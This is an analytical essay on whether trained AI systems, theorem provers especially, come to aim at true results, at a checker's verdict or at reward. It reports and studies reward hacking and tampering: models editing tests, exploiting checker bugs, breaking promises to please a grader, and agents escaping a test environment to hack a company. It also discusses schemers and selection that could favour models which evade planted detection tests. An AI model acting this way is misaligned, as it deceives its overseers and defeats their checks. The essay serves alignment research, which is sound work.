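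*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different difficulty. No program can compute the universal prior, so the manipulators can study only approximations to it. Anyone who needs answers in practice will use an approximation that favours fast programs over very slow ones, such as a program that simulates whole galaxies before it outputs anything. One reply was that the manipulators don't have to compute the prior to exploit it, just as an expert advising a government can guess which signals will win its trust without building a copy of it.

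The argument remains disputed. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a former sceptic takes it more seriously than before but still has many reservations. The point about speed seems strong for the predictions of a real AI, which has to get answers in reasonable time. It is less reassuring for a definition, which can refer to the simplest program however slow it is. Designers could write a penalty for slow programs into the definition. This would probably help Christiano's version, because a model of one brain runs much faster than a simulation of a universe with a civilization in it. It would help QACI less, because QACI has to find its files inside a whole world, and simulating the right world is slow too.

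### Getting a system to adopt the definition

A medical AI that optimized a good definition of U would be much like a prover that optimizes for validity. Fooling its doctors or replacing its supervisors would not raise its score, unless U happened to value such things. But someone would first have to write the definition, with nothing like a proof checker's kernel to catch mistakes, and then make the AI pursue it.

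Developers can't train an AI on U the way they train a prover on a checker's verdicts, because nobody can compute the score U assigns. Orthogonal plans to design an AI that takes a formal goal as input and returns actions that pursue it. Developers of today's leading models instead shape the models' behavior through training, which for most tasks relies on people's judgments and other things that a system could influence.

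*Superintelligence 21*, a discussion of the chapter in which Bostrom describes Christiano's proposal, imagines an owner who says "friendly" whenever the AI does something good. One kind of AI treats the word as a clue to something hidden that it cares about, and another just wants to hear the word. A participant objected that both fit the training data equally well, and that an AI might learn to torture its owner until he said "friendly". The reply was that saying the word makes an action a training example but doesn't make it friendly. An AI that understood the word this way would have no reason to torture its owner, but the reply doesn't explain why training would produce that AI rather than the other.

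## Arguments about which target training instills

Suppose a prover submits 10,000 attempted proofs in training, and Lean accepts the 6,000 valid ones and rejects the rest. A prover whose target is validity and one whose target is Lean's verdict could both have written those attempts and would have received the same rewards. The update depends only on the submitted texts and their rewards, so it can't favour one target over the other.

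Let D be the record of submissions and rewards. By Bayes' rule, an observer who wants to know which prover produced it should calculate

$$\frac{P(\text{validity} \mid D)}{P(\text{verdict} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{validity})}{P(D \mid \text{verdict})} \times \frac{P(\text{validity})}{P(\text{verdict})}$$

If both provers would have produced the same record, the first fraction on the right is 1, so someone who started with even odds still has even odds after 10,000 proofs.

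This assumes that Lean accepts every valid proof the prover submits and no invalid ones. When Lean accepts an invalid proof, training rewards an output that fails the validity target. A time limit like Kim and Yun's is harmless, but it still moves a prover slightly from validity towards acceptance because it favours proofs that Lean can check quickly.

Where the checker's verdict and validity agree, which of the two a model learns to optimize for depends on other factors, such as the concepts it has already learned and the strategies it happens to try during training.

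### Cohen's argument that advanced agents will test the signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent which learns its goal from observations can never separate a message from what it is about. If people send a large reward because something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes the same problem with an agent trained to put an apricot on a plate, which might instead learn to make fake apricots or take control of the reward button.

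In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well. The "distal" hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the "proximal" hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. For a prover, the distal hypothesis is that valid proofs earn a 1, and the proximal hypothesis is that any output reported as accepted earns a 1.

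Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022) lists six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about its environment, including hypotheses about where reward comes from.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large initial bias against the proximal hypothesis.
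4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs a test. It could hold a paper with a higher number in front of the camera and find that its reward follows the paper. A prover could submit a bogus proof that exploits a bug it has found in the checker. If the proof earns a 1, the distal hypothesis is false. The last two assumptions make the result catastrophic. Once the agent knows that only the signal counts, it gains by securing the signal against anyone who might interfere, and it wins the resulting contest with people.

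Assumptions 2 and 4 depend on how much future the agent cares about. Suppose a prover has n theorems left and a 0.3 chance of honestly proving each. It knows a bug that might work every time, and it assigns a probability q to the proximal hypothesis. If it spends one attempt on a test and the proximal hypothesis is true, it earns n. If the distal hypothesis is true, it wastes the attempt and expects 0.3(n − 1). Testing beats honest search, which is worth 0.3n, when

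$$q > \frac{0.3}{0.7n + 0.3}$$

With one theorem left, the prover should test only if q is above 30%. With ten left, the threshold is about 4%, and with a thousand it is about 0.04%. This is why Cohen regards short-sighted agents as a way to avoid the problem. A penalty for getting caught would also raise the threshold.

Assumption 3 depends most on the setting, and Cohen thinks it fails for an agent that has only seen chessboards. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess is much simpler than one about a planet with a computer that simulates chess and stores the result in memory. A prover that sees only hypotheses and goals in Lean seems to be in a similar position. But many provers start out as language models that have read about computers, software bugs and Lean, so they can represent the proximal hypothesis with little extra complexity. Cohen expects most advanced agents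 to start with such knowledge of the world.

One of the interviewers asked whether developers could show the agent that some rewards don't count. For example, they might give a prover bogus proofs that Lean accepted and mark the rewards as mistakes. Cohen answers that the proximal hypothesis can accommodate this by becoming "reward is what the machine reports, unless someone marks it as a mistake". This change makes the proximal hypothesis more complicated, while the distal one stays the same. With enough such corrections, an agent might stop taking the proximal hypothesis seriously, and Cohen would like people to study whether that could work.

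He gives odds that the assumptions fail for very advanced agents whose developers aren't trying to avoid the problem, and he means these odds to be generous to sceptics. They include a 40% chance that at least 40% of these agents violate assumption 2, and a 25% chance that at least 35% violate assumption 3.

### Turner's reply

The calculation about testing assumed that the prover wants reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner (who writes as TurnTrout and is not the Turner who wrote *Computational Intention*) argued that training does not have to produce such an agent. In his account, reward determines which computations the learning algorithm strengthens, and the trained system need not value reward or even represent it.

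Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a can. The training update strengthens whatever led to that action, such as a circuit that makes the robot reach for trash when trash is in view. If the robot didn't represent reward at the time, the update had no such representation to strengthen. Similarly, when a prover splits a goal into cases and Lean accepts the proof, the update makes splitting more likely in similar situations, whether or not the prover represented Lean's verdict.

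Turner rejects the argument that training must select for agents that want reward because it selects for high reward. He points out that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly don't aim at that. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. In a prover's training, validity accompanies reward as long as the checker works.

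He adds that an agent that already cares about trash would have a reason not to press the reward button, because pressing it would train the agent to press the button more and collect less trash. A TI-considering agent protects its reward function for much the same reason.

Turner limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly without a model of the world. He also defines a reward optimizer narrowly, as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. By that definition, a prover that optimizes only for Lean accepting its proofs, and not for the number the training software records, may not be a reward optimizer. So even if Turner is right, training could instill the verdict target.

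Cohen replied that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward deliberately. For example, an agent that gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to use the early tries to find out what raises the score, and then do that. He argues that whether the agent wants the score for its own sake or for some further reason makes no difference, because it behaves the same way.

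This reply seems weaker for provers. A player of a new game has to learn from the score what counts as success, but a prover is given the formal statement and can know the rules of proof, so it can tell whether a draft is valid without seeing any reward. It needs the reward only to learn the checker's peculiarities, such as a time limit. An AI that does many kinds of work besides proofs would be closer to Cohen's player.

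Other critics think Turner's claim applies to too few learning methods. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a forum question, the writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner accepts this for AIXI, an idealized agent that plans by maximizing predicted reward, and he suspects that the answer depends on how much of a running system's computation is search.

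Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he thought that an agent would acquire other values before it learned that reward existed, as children love their friends long before they hear about dopamine. In a later essay, he concedes that language models already know the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Models may also have read that smart AIs always pursue reward, and come to behave that way themselves. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, but still predicts that standard training won't produce it without special encouragement. Gaming alone would not count against this prediction; a system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal itself.

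### Selection among motives

Turner's point about red objects leaves open which of the things that accompany reward a system will pursue. Mallen and Shlegeris take up this question in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it leads to causes training to strengthen it. They identify three kinds of motive that can do as well as possible under this process, and each has a counterpart in provers:

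- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something closely tied to keeping its influence. Such a prover might want Lean to accept its proofs.
- A schemer wants something further off and gets reward as a means to it. Such a prover might write accepted proofs so that people will deploy it and give it access to more computers.
- A kludge is a patchwork of narrower drives that together earn high reward. Such a prover might like short proofs, closed goals and files without error messages.

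A prover that aims only at validity earns as much reward as these three if the checker makes no mistakes. If the checker sometimes accepts invalid proofs, that prover misses reward that the others can get, so training selects against it.

Selection alone doesn't settle which motive will emerge. Mallen and Shlegeris compare it to evidence in Bayesian reasoning, which one has to combine with a prior. The prior includes whatever the model learned from human writing and any tendency of neural networks towards simple or fast computations. A prover trained on thousands of mathematics papers may start with a strong tendency to treat a proof as an argument that has to be right. Training might never change that tendency if the prover never tries an exploit.

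The prior is also the weakest part of the predictions. One argument for expecting schemers is that many different long-term goals would lead to scheming. A commenter objected that counting goals this way is invalid without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn, and nobody has a good one.

The kludge may be the most natural guess for a prover trained only on Lean problems, since the same few habits help with most of them. More varied training might favour something more general. *Physics of RL* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which each attempt either does or doesn't involve reasoning about reward. If such reasoning helps on average and carries over from task to task at least as well as narrower skills do, it comes to dominate when training is varied enough, even if it is rare at first.

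One reader replied that reasoning about reward may just be extra work on top of the skill each task needs. This seems right for honest proofs, since thinking "Lean has to accept this" doesn't help a model find a missing lemma. Such reasoning helps mainly when an exploit is available.

Two systems that both seek reward may differ in which reward they want. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) separates agents that want reward only on the current training episode from those that also want it beyond that episode, for example for every system with the same parameters. Only a prover of the second kind has a reason to leave behind an altered checker that accepts the next prover's bogus proofs. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) also warns that focusing on reward alone overlooks similar motives that carry different risks.

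*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) concedes that the original account left out an AI's own reflection on what to want, which might be the main cause of its motives. It also gives more weight to the possibility, which the original discussed only briefly, that motives could spread between AIs that share memories, much as culture spreads between people. A prover that reflected on its habits might conclude that it had always cared about true theorems, or that it had always cared about the checker's acceptance, and its past rewards wouldn't determine which.

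### How an exploit spreads

A small model shows when training favours an exploit. Suppose a prover has two strategies, honest search and a trick that gets invalid proofs accepted. Let p be the share of its attempts that use the trick, and let r be the average reward of each strategy. A simple rule for how training changes the share is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(r_{\text{exploit}} - r_{\text{honest}})$$

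This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a gene spreads through a population. On problems where both strategies succeed, the difference in reward is 0 and the share never changes. Where honest search fails and the trick works, the difference is 1. The odds p/(1 − p) then grow exponentially, and the share rises from 0.001 to one half in a time of ln 999, or about 6.9. The units are arbitrary, but they allow comparisons when the trick always works:

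| Share of problems that honest search solves | Difference in reward | Time for the trick to go from 0.001 to one half |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | never |
| 99% | 0.01 | 691 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 35 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 9.9 |
| 0% | 1 | 6.9 |

A model can learn to exploit a bug in the checker only from problems that honest search can't solve, and only until someone notices the bug. Nothing in the training equation represents a belief about the checker, so the exploit could just be a habit of calling a certain tactic when stuck, as may have happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

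Kim and Yun's scoring formula gives the same result for a single theorem. Suppose one of eight attempts uses the trick. If the other seven find valid proofs, all eight receive a 1 and the model learns nothing from them. If the other seven fail, the attempt that uses the trick scores about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4.

A repair stops the trick from earning any reward, but it doesn't remove the habit everywhere. The trick dies out on problems that honest search can solve, because it now earns less than honest search. On problems that neither strategy can now solve, both earn 0, so the trick stays as common as it was.

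The times depend heavily on the update rule. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) uses a rule closer to common algorithms, in which a strategy the model rarely tries is also rarely reinforced. When only the trick works, that rule gives a time of about 506 instead of 6.9. Real training also uses a limited number of samples. In a round the size of DeepSeek's, with 32 attempts at each of 256 theorems, a trick with a share of 0.001 would appear in about eight attempts.

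In one of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and a hack always succeeds. If the model uses the hack rarely enough at first, it learns to work honestly, and stopping training then would leave an honest model. With enough further training, it switches to the hack.

Geodesic also consider two motives that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between them would stay constant. Under Geodesic's rule, the ratio shifts further towards whichever motive is more common at the start as the model learns to stop failing. Training could therefore strengthen an early leaning towards validity or acceptance even if the reward favours neither. Geodesic stress that their toy models don't prove that language models learn this way.

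### Planted false statements

If unnoticed bugs are what train a model to aim for the checker's verdict, developers need a way to find them. In the forum thread about DeepSeek's bogus proofs, GasStationManager suggested planting "canaries", statements known to be false, among the training problems. If Lean accepts a proof of one, Lean or the software around it has a bug. A variant is to plant a statement together with its negation and look for cases where the checker accepts proofs of both. Developers don't need to know which of the two is false, so they could use open conjectures. A system like AlphaProof, which tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, already produces such pairs.

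Suppose a prover uses a trick in one attempt out of 1,000. If it makes 32 attempts at each of 100 false statements, the chance that it uses the trick at least once is about 96%. But it may use the trick less often on false statements than on true ones because, as Rute pointed out in the thread, a language model may not seriously try to prove something blatantly false. If it used the trick a tenth as often on the false statements, the chance of catching it would fall to about 27%, so these statements need to look plausible.

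Planted false statements also need careful scoring. Honest search can't prove them, so if an accepted "proof" earned a reward of 1, only tricking the checker would be rewarded on these statements, and training would reinforce it. The training software has to withhold that reward and alert the developers.

GasStationManager worried that if the developers throw away each model that the plants catch, they may be left with models that have "evolved" to avoid the plants. Suppose that out of 100 training runs, 60 produce provers that never use the trick, 30 produce provers that use it on anything, and 10 produce provers that use it only on statements that look true. Discarding the 30 lowers the share of exploiting provers from 40% to about 14%. But the plants can't catch the other 10 exploiting provers, and if the developers then keep the prover with the most accepted proofs, they will probably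 choose one of those 10.

GasStationManager didn't know whether this would happen in practice. Mallen and Shlegeris describe the same danger in any process where developers test models and discard the ones that fail. An AI that cares only about its current reward may reveal this, for instance by accepting a credible offer of reward for bad behaviour. An AI that wants to be deployed has a reason to pass the test, so repeated testing could select for it.

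Developers can reduce this pressure by treating a catch as a fault in the checker as well as in the model. If they fix the bug and resume training from a copy of the model saved before the trick spread, the trick no longer works on any problem, so a prover that avoids the planted problems has no advantage.

Catching a prover exploiting a bug in the checker also doesn't show which target it has, since a prover optimizing for validity might have done so by mistake. Developers could explain the bug to the prover and see whether it still exploits it for a reward. But a prover optimizing for acceptance might also decline if it suspects a test and expects many more theorems.

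## Evidence from trained models

Researchers have studied reward tampering in language models since at least 2024, when Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues published *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues followed in 2025 with *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. "Reward hacking" is the usual name for getting high reward without doing the intended task, and it covers both gaming and tampering. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite the 2025 work as evidence that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers didn't intend can also make it misbehave on prompts unlike those in its training. Their explanation is that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. (A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs, such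 as Lean with its scoring script.)

Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy. Developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, which brings their instructions closer to what they reward, but the model may still generalize badly.

Chess is a close parallel to proof. The rules determine whether a sequence of moves wins, but a program reads the result from a stored position. A player with access to the computer can change that position and get a winning verdict without winning by the rules. Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research studied this kind of cheating by models in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025).

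It is still unclear why the model did this. It may have been aiming to make the program declare a win, or to get a reward that it expected to follow. It may have been repeating a trick that training had reinforced, without any goal. Or it may have misread the task as allowing any way of winning.

### Training against a flawed verifier

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where it is possible to calculate exactly how far a model's reward has drifted from what the developers wanted, which can't be done for most tasks. A program allows or blocks a request from an AI agent based on ten facts, such as the user's role and which tool the agent wants to use. The model must explain the decision by citing the facts that produced it. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a second program can work out exactly which facts mattered in each case.

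The true score combines precision P, the share of the cited facts that mattered, with recall R, the share of the needed facts that the explanation cites:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

It also penalizes excessive length and wrong decisions. One of the flawed verifiers checks only whether the cited facts are sufficient to determine the decision, so citing all ten facts always passes. If three facts matter and an explanation cites those three plus five others, the explanation gets full marks from this verifier, even though its precision is 3/8 and its true score is about 0.55.

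Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of several verifiers. The model's true score before training was 0.731.

| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| A language model as judge | 0.865 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Random errors about 15% of the facts | 0.678 and 0.648 (two runs) |
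| Checks only sufficiency | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |

In the first run with the sufficiency check, the verifier's score was 0.940 at the end, although the true score had fallen to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant facts. The verifier that checked only the decision did less damage because the model nearly always got the decision right. In 137 of the 150 steps, the model's attempts all earned the same reward, which gave it nothing to learn from.

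How much a verifier hurts depends on how often it prefers the worse of two answers, and on whether it tends to score answers too high or too low. If s is the probability that it prefers the worse answer, and u is the share of training steps in which attempts get different scores, the loss in true score was roughly

$$\text{loss} \approx \beta \, s \, u$$

with β = 1.81 for verifiers that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.5, the losses would be about 0.18 and 0.08. Only the general pattern held up when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with other software and models. The sufficiency check lowered the true score in all ten further runs, but by between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. One model that started out weak at the task was barely affected until they gave it more initial training, after which it padded too.

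If the pattern carries over to provers, a soundness bug would do more damage than a time limit, because the bug can make the checker accept invalid proofs, while the time limit can make it reject valid ones. Arunkumar and colleagues write that verifiers in mathematics are exact. This is a slight overstatement, since DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to get proofs with missing steps past Lean's front end.

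The experiment is strong evidence that training follows the verifier's verdict even when that verdict is wrong. It doesn't show that the model represents the verifier, and a habit of citing too much would explain the results just as well. The model also kept padding its explanations when it had to explain decisions under real policies it had never seen, with no training reward. It cited nearly every relevant fact and many irrelevant ones.

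### Tests that contradict the instructions

Larger models can recognize tests and choose whether to satisfy them. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took coding tasks with automatic tests and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions imply that f(2) is 4, the changed test might require 5. They changed a single expected value in the "one-off" version. They kept the original test alongside the changed one in the "conflicting" version, so no program could pass both without cheating. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that a model had cheated.

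GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software, and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on short programming problems.

Some models tampered with the tests by editing them, while others gamed them by writing code that behaved differently when it recognized a test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing tests made up more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. Making the tests read-only therefore worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, but it couldn't stop the gaming. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating but worsened performance on the ordinary tasks.

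How often the models cheated on the short problems depended heavily on the instructions. When Zhong and colleagues told them to follow the specification and pass all tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the tasks where they couldn't do both. The rate stayed above 85% when the instructions no longer asked them to pass the tests, which suggests that they weren't cheating only because their orders conflicted. It fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3 when the instructions told them to stop and report any faulty test.

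Strict instructions were less effective on the SWE-bench tasks, where they lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54%. Giving it a way to stop and call for a human lowered the rate further, to 9%. A model optimizing only for passing tests would have had no reason to use this option, because calling for a human doesn't pass any. Much of GPT-5's cheating therefore seems to have come from the lack of an acceptable alternative. GPT-5 may also have treated the new option as a hint about what the grader would approve. The results can't rule this out, because a model that follows its instructions and a model that predicts what will earn approval would both have stopped.

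### Cheating by models that know the rules

A clear prohibition can reduce cheating without ending it, which suggests that misunderstanding is not the only cause. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges. Without any warning, 37.1% of their successes involved cheating, for example by finding a published solution online. The harshest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under this prompt, eight models still succeeded at least once by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

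The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests. It counted a model as cheating if the model left the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. A language model searched the records for violations and may have missed some, so AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. All five models cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

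Some of these models had clearly understood the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about prohibited actions and then taking those actions anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. Misreading the task can't explain these cases, though it may explain many of the cases that disappeared under Kouremetis's stricter prompts.

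In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) calls this a prominent case of reward hacking. Looking up the answers makes much more sense for a system that aims at a good result on the evaluation than for one that aims to solve the problems. But the incident doesn't show whether the agents expected a reward.

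### Cheats that a reviewer has rejected

A system that optimizes for acceptance gains little from using a trick that it predicts the checker will reject. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested a similar claim in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six models. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions.

When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In other experiments, Vaid changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled "accepted", but most also copied one labeled "rejected". Even after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down, 34% of agents cheated.

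This looks more like imitation than pursuit of a verdict. But the labels did have some effect, and an agent might copy a rejected cheat because it still passes the visible tests and the reviewer might miss it next time.

The behaviour also carried over to a different problem, for which the record was empty. On that problem, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. An agent can evidently form something like a habit from a single example. Provers that share their drafts might spread an exploit in the same way, even if the developers reject every proof that uses it.

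### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, try to measure a model's aim more directly. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As with provers, ordinary behaviour doesn't show whether a model is reward-seeking or does what its developers want, so Højmark and colleagues change the model's beliefs about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

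Højmark and colleagues trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the grader's preferences as facts, because a model that was only told the preferences in its prompt might not believe them or might suspect a test. In one experiment, one copy of the model learned that the grader likes single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership likes double ones. Another copy learned the reverse. If the first copy writes single quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

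The opposition between the two preferences matters. In preliminary experiments, the documents described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that everyone else shared it, so they might have followed the grader just to please the user.

The main experiments used checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

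| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On that scale, the late checkpoint's gap is

$$\ln\frac{0.87}{0.13} - \ln\frac{0.09}{0.91} \approx 1.90 + 2.31 = 4.2$$

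while the early checkpoint's is about 0.75. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasons that the grader will run the tests, and then decides to make the promise and break it.

The same tendency appeared in conflicts over coding style, where nothing moral was at stake. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the late checkpoint favored the grader more strongly than the early one did, whether the other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the two checkpoints differed much less. The shift toward the grader was not uniform, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

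Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by changing the tests. In the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The invented documents contained nothing about changing tests, so a narrow habit of changing them wouldn't explain why these models wrote their loops differently. The models seem to have learned something more general about pleasing graders.

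To check the method, the researchers also built three models, each built to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the model built to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already favoured the grader.

These are the best results so far on what trained models aim at, and they suggest that the late o3 checkpoint aims at the grader's approval more than at the developers' wishes. They don't show whether the model aims at the verdict or the reward, because the invented documents describe what the grader rewards, and approval and reward come together. They also don't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification.

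The upward trend comes from a single training run, and the version of o3 that people used had gone through safety training. Højmark and colleagues add that a model may recognize such an experiment as a test. In one transcript, a model writes that it should side with users because graders will reward that.

Other evidence comes from what models write while they reason. Without any invented documents, the o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts on tasks designed to bring this out, and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues picked for its clarity, the user asks for an odd number, but a note in the file shows that the grader rewards even ones. The model disregards the user and chooses the accepted answer over the correct one.

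Models can also think about graders without writing about them. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Anthropic also suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that some of its reward had depended on thinking about the grader.

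### Cheating rates in December 2026

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others that InternetUA reported.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
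|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The range of rates shows that training a capable model doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. Højmark and colleagues note that in June the evaluation organization METR detected a higher cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested. OpenAI's models may have improved quickly, but METR used a different test, so the two results don't show whether cheating fell.

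The rates include more than attempts to fool a checker. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent meant to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent may have been careless or misread the task, so the deletion is weak evidence about whether it wanted a favourable verdict.

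A low rate is also ambiguous because, as Højmark and colleagues warn, a model that optimizes for the grader's judgment may do very well on safety tests.

Running a benchmark doesn't normally update the model, so cheating on one brings no training reward. Models that cheat anyway may be aiming for the verdict itself, repeating what worked in training, or misidentifying the test as training. Cheating rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

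### Why provers may look more honest

People have seen surprisingly little exploitation in Lean. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless someone explicitly asked it to, and he calls the worry theoretical. He mentions only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky.

Provers do cheat in other ways, as *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* and the audit by Vamshi and Yang showed. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a prover that learned to produce fake proofs that compile in Lean. Its developers sorted these into nine types, and they now turn each submission into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, and compare it with the original problem to detect anything that shouldn't have changed.

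These cases don't necessarily contradict Breitner, who was writing about agents that deliberately look for bugs in Lean. A prover can pick up a trick in training by accident.

The difference in opportunity may explain much of this. In ImpossibleBench, the models had access to the tests and could edit one in a few seconds. To exploit a proof checker, a model must find a bug in a small program that many people have examined, and the developers will fix the bug once they learn of it. Many theorems are easier to prove than such a bug is to find. Breitner's observation is therefore reassuring about how provers behave now, but it doesn't show that they aim for validity. Nobody has published an experiment like that of Højmark and colleagues on a prover that knows about an unfixed kernel bug.

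### How to tell the aims apart

A prover would be a good subject for such an experiment, because the rules of proof settle which answers are correct. Suppose researchers give it two drafts for the same statement. One is a valid proof that takes 20 seconds to check, but the checker stops after 15 seconds and reports a failure. The other is bogus, but it exploits a bug and will pass. The researchers explain all of this and ask the prover to submit one draft. They also vary what they say about the reward:

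| What the prover believes about the reward | Validity target | Verdict target | Reward target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance earns 1 | valid draft | bogus draft | bogus draft |
| Nobody will record a reward | valid draft | bogus draft | no preference |
| The valid draft earns 1 although the checker fails it | valid draft | bogus draft | valid draft |

A prover with the program target would have no preference between the two drafts in any of these cases, because the program would eventually accept both if nobody stopped it.

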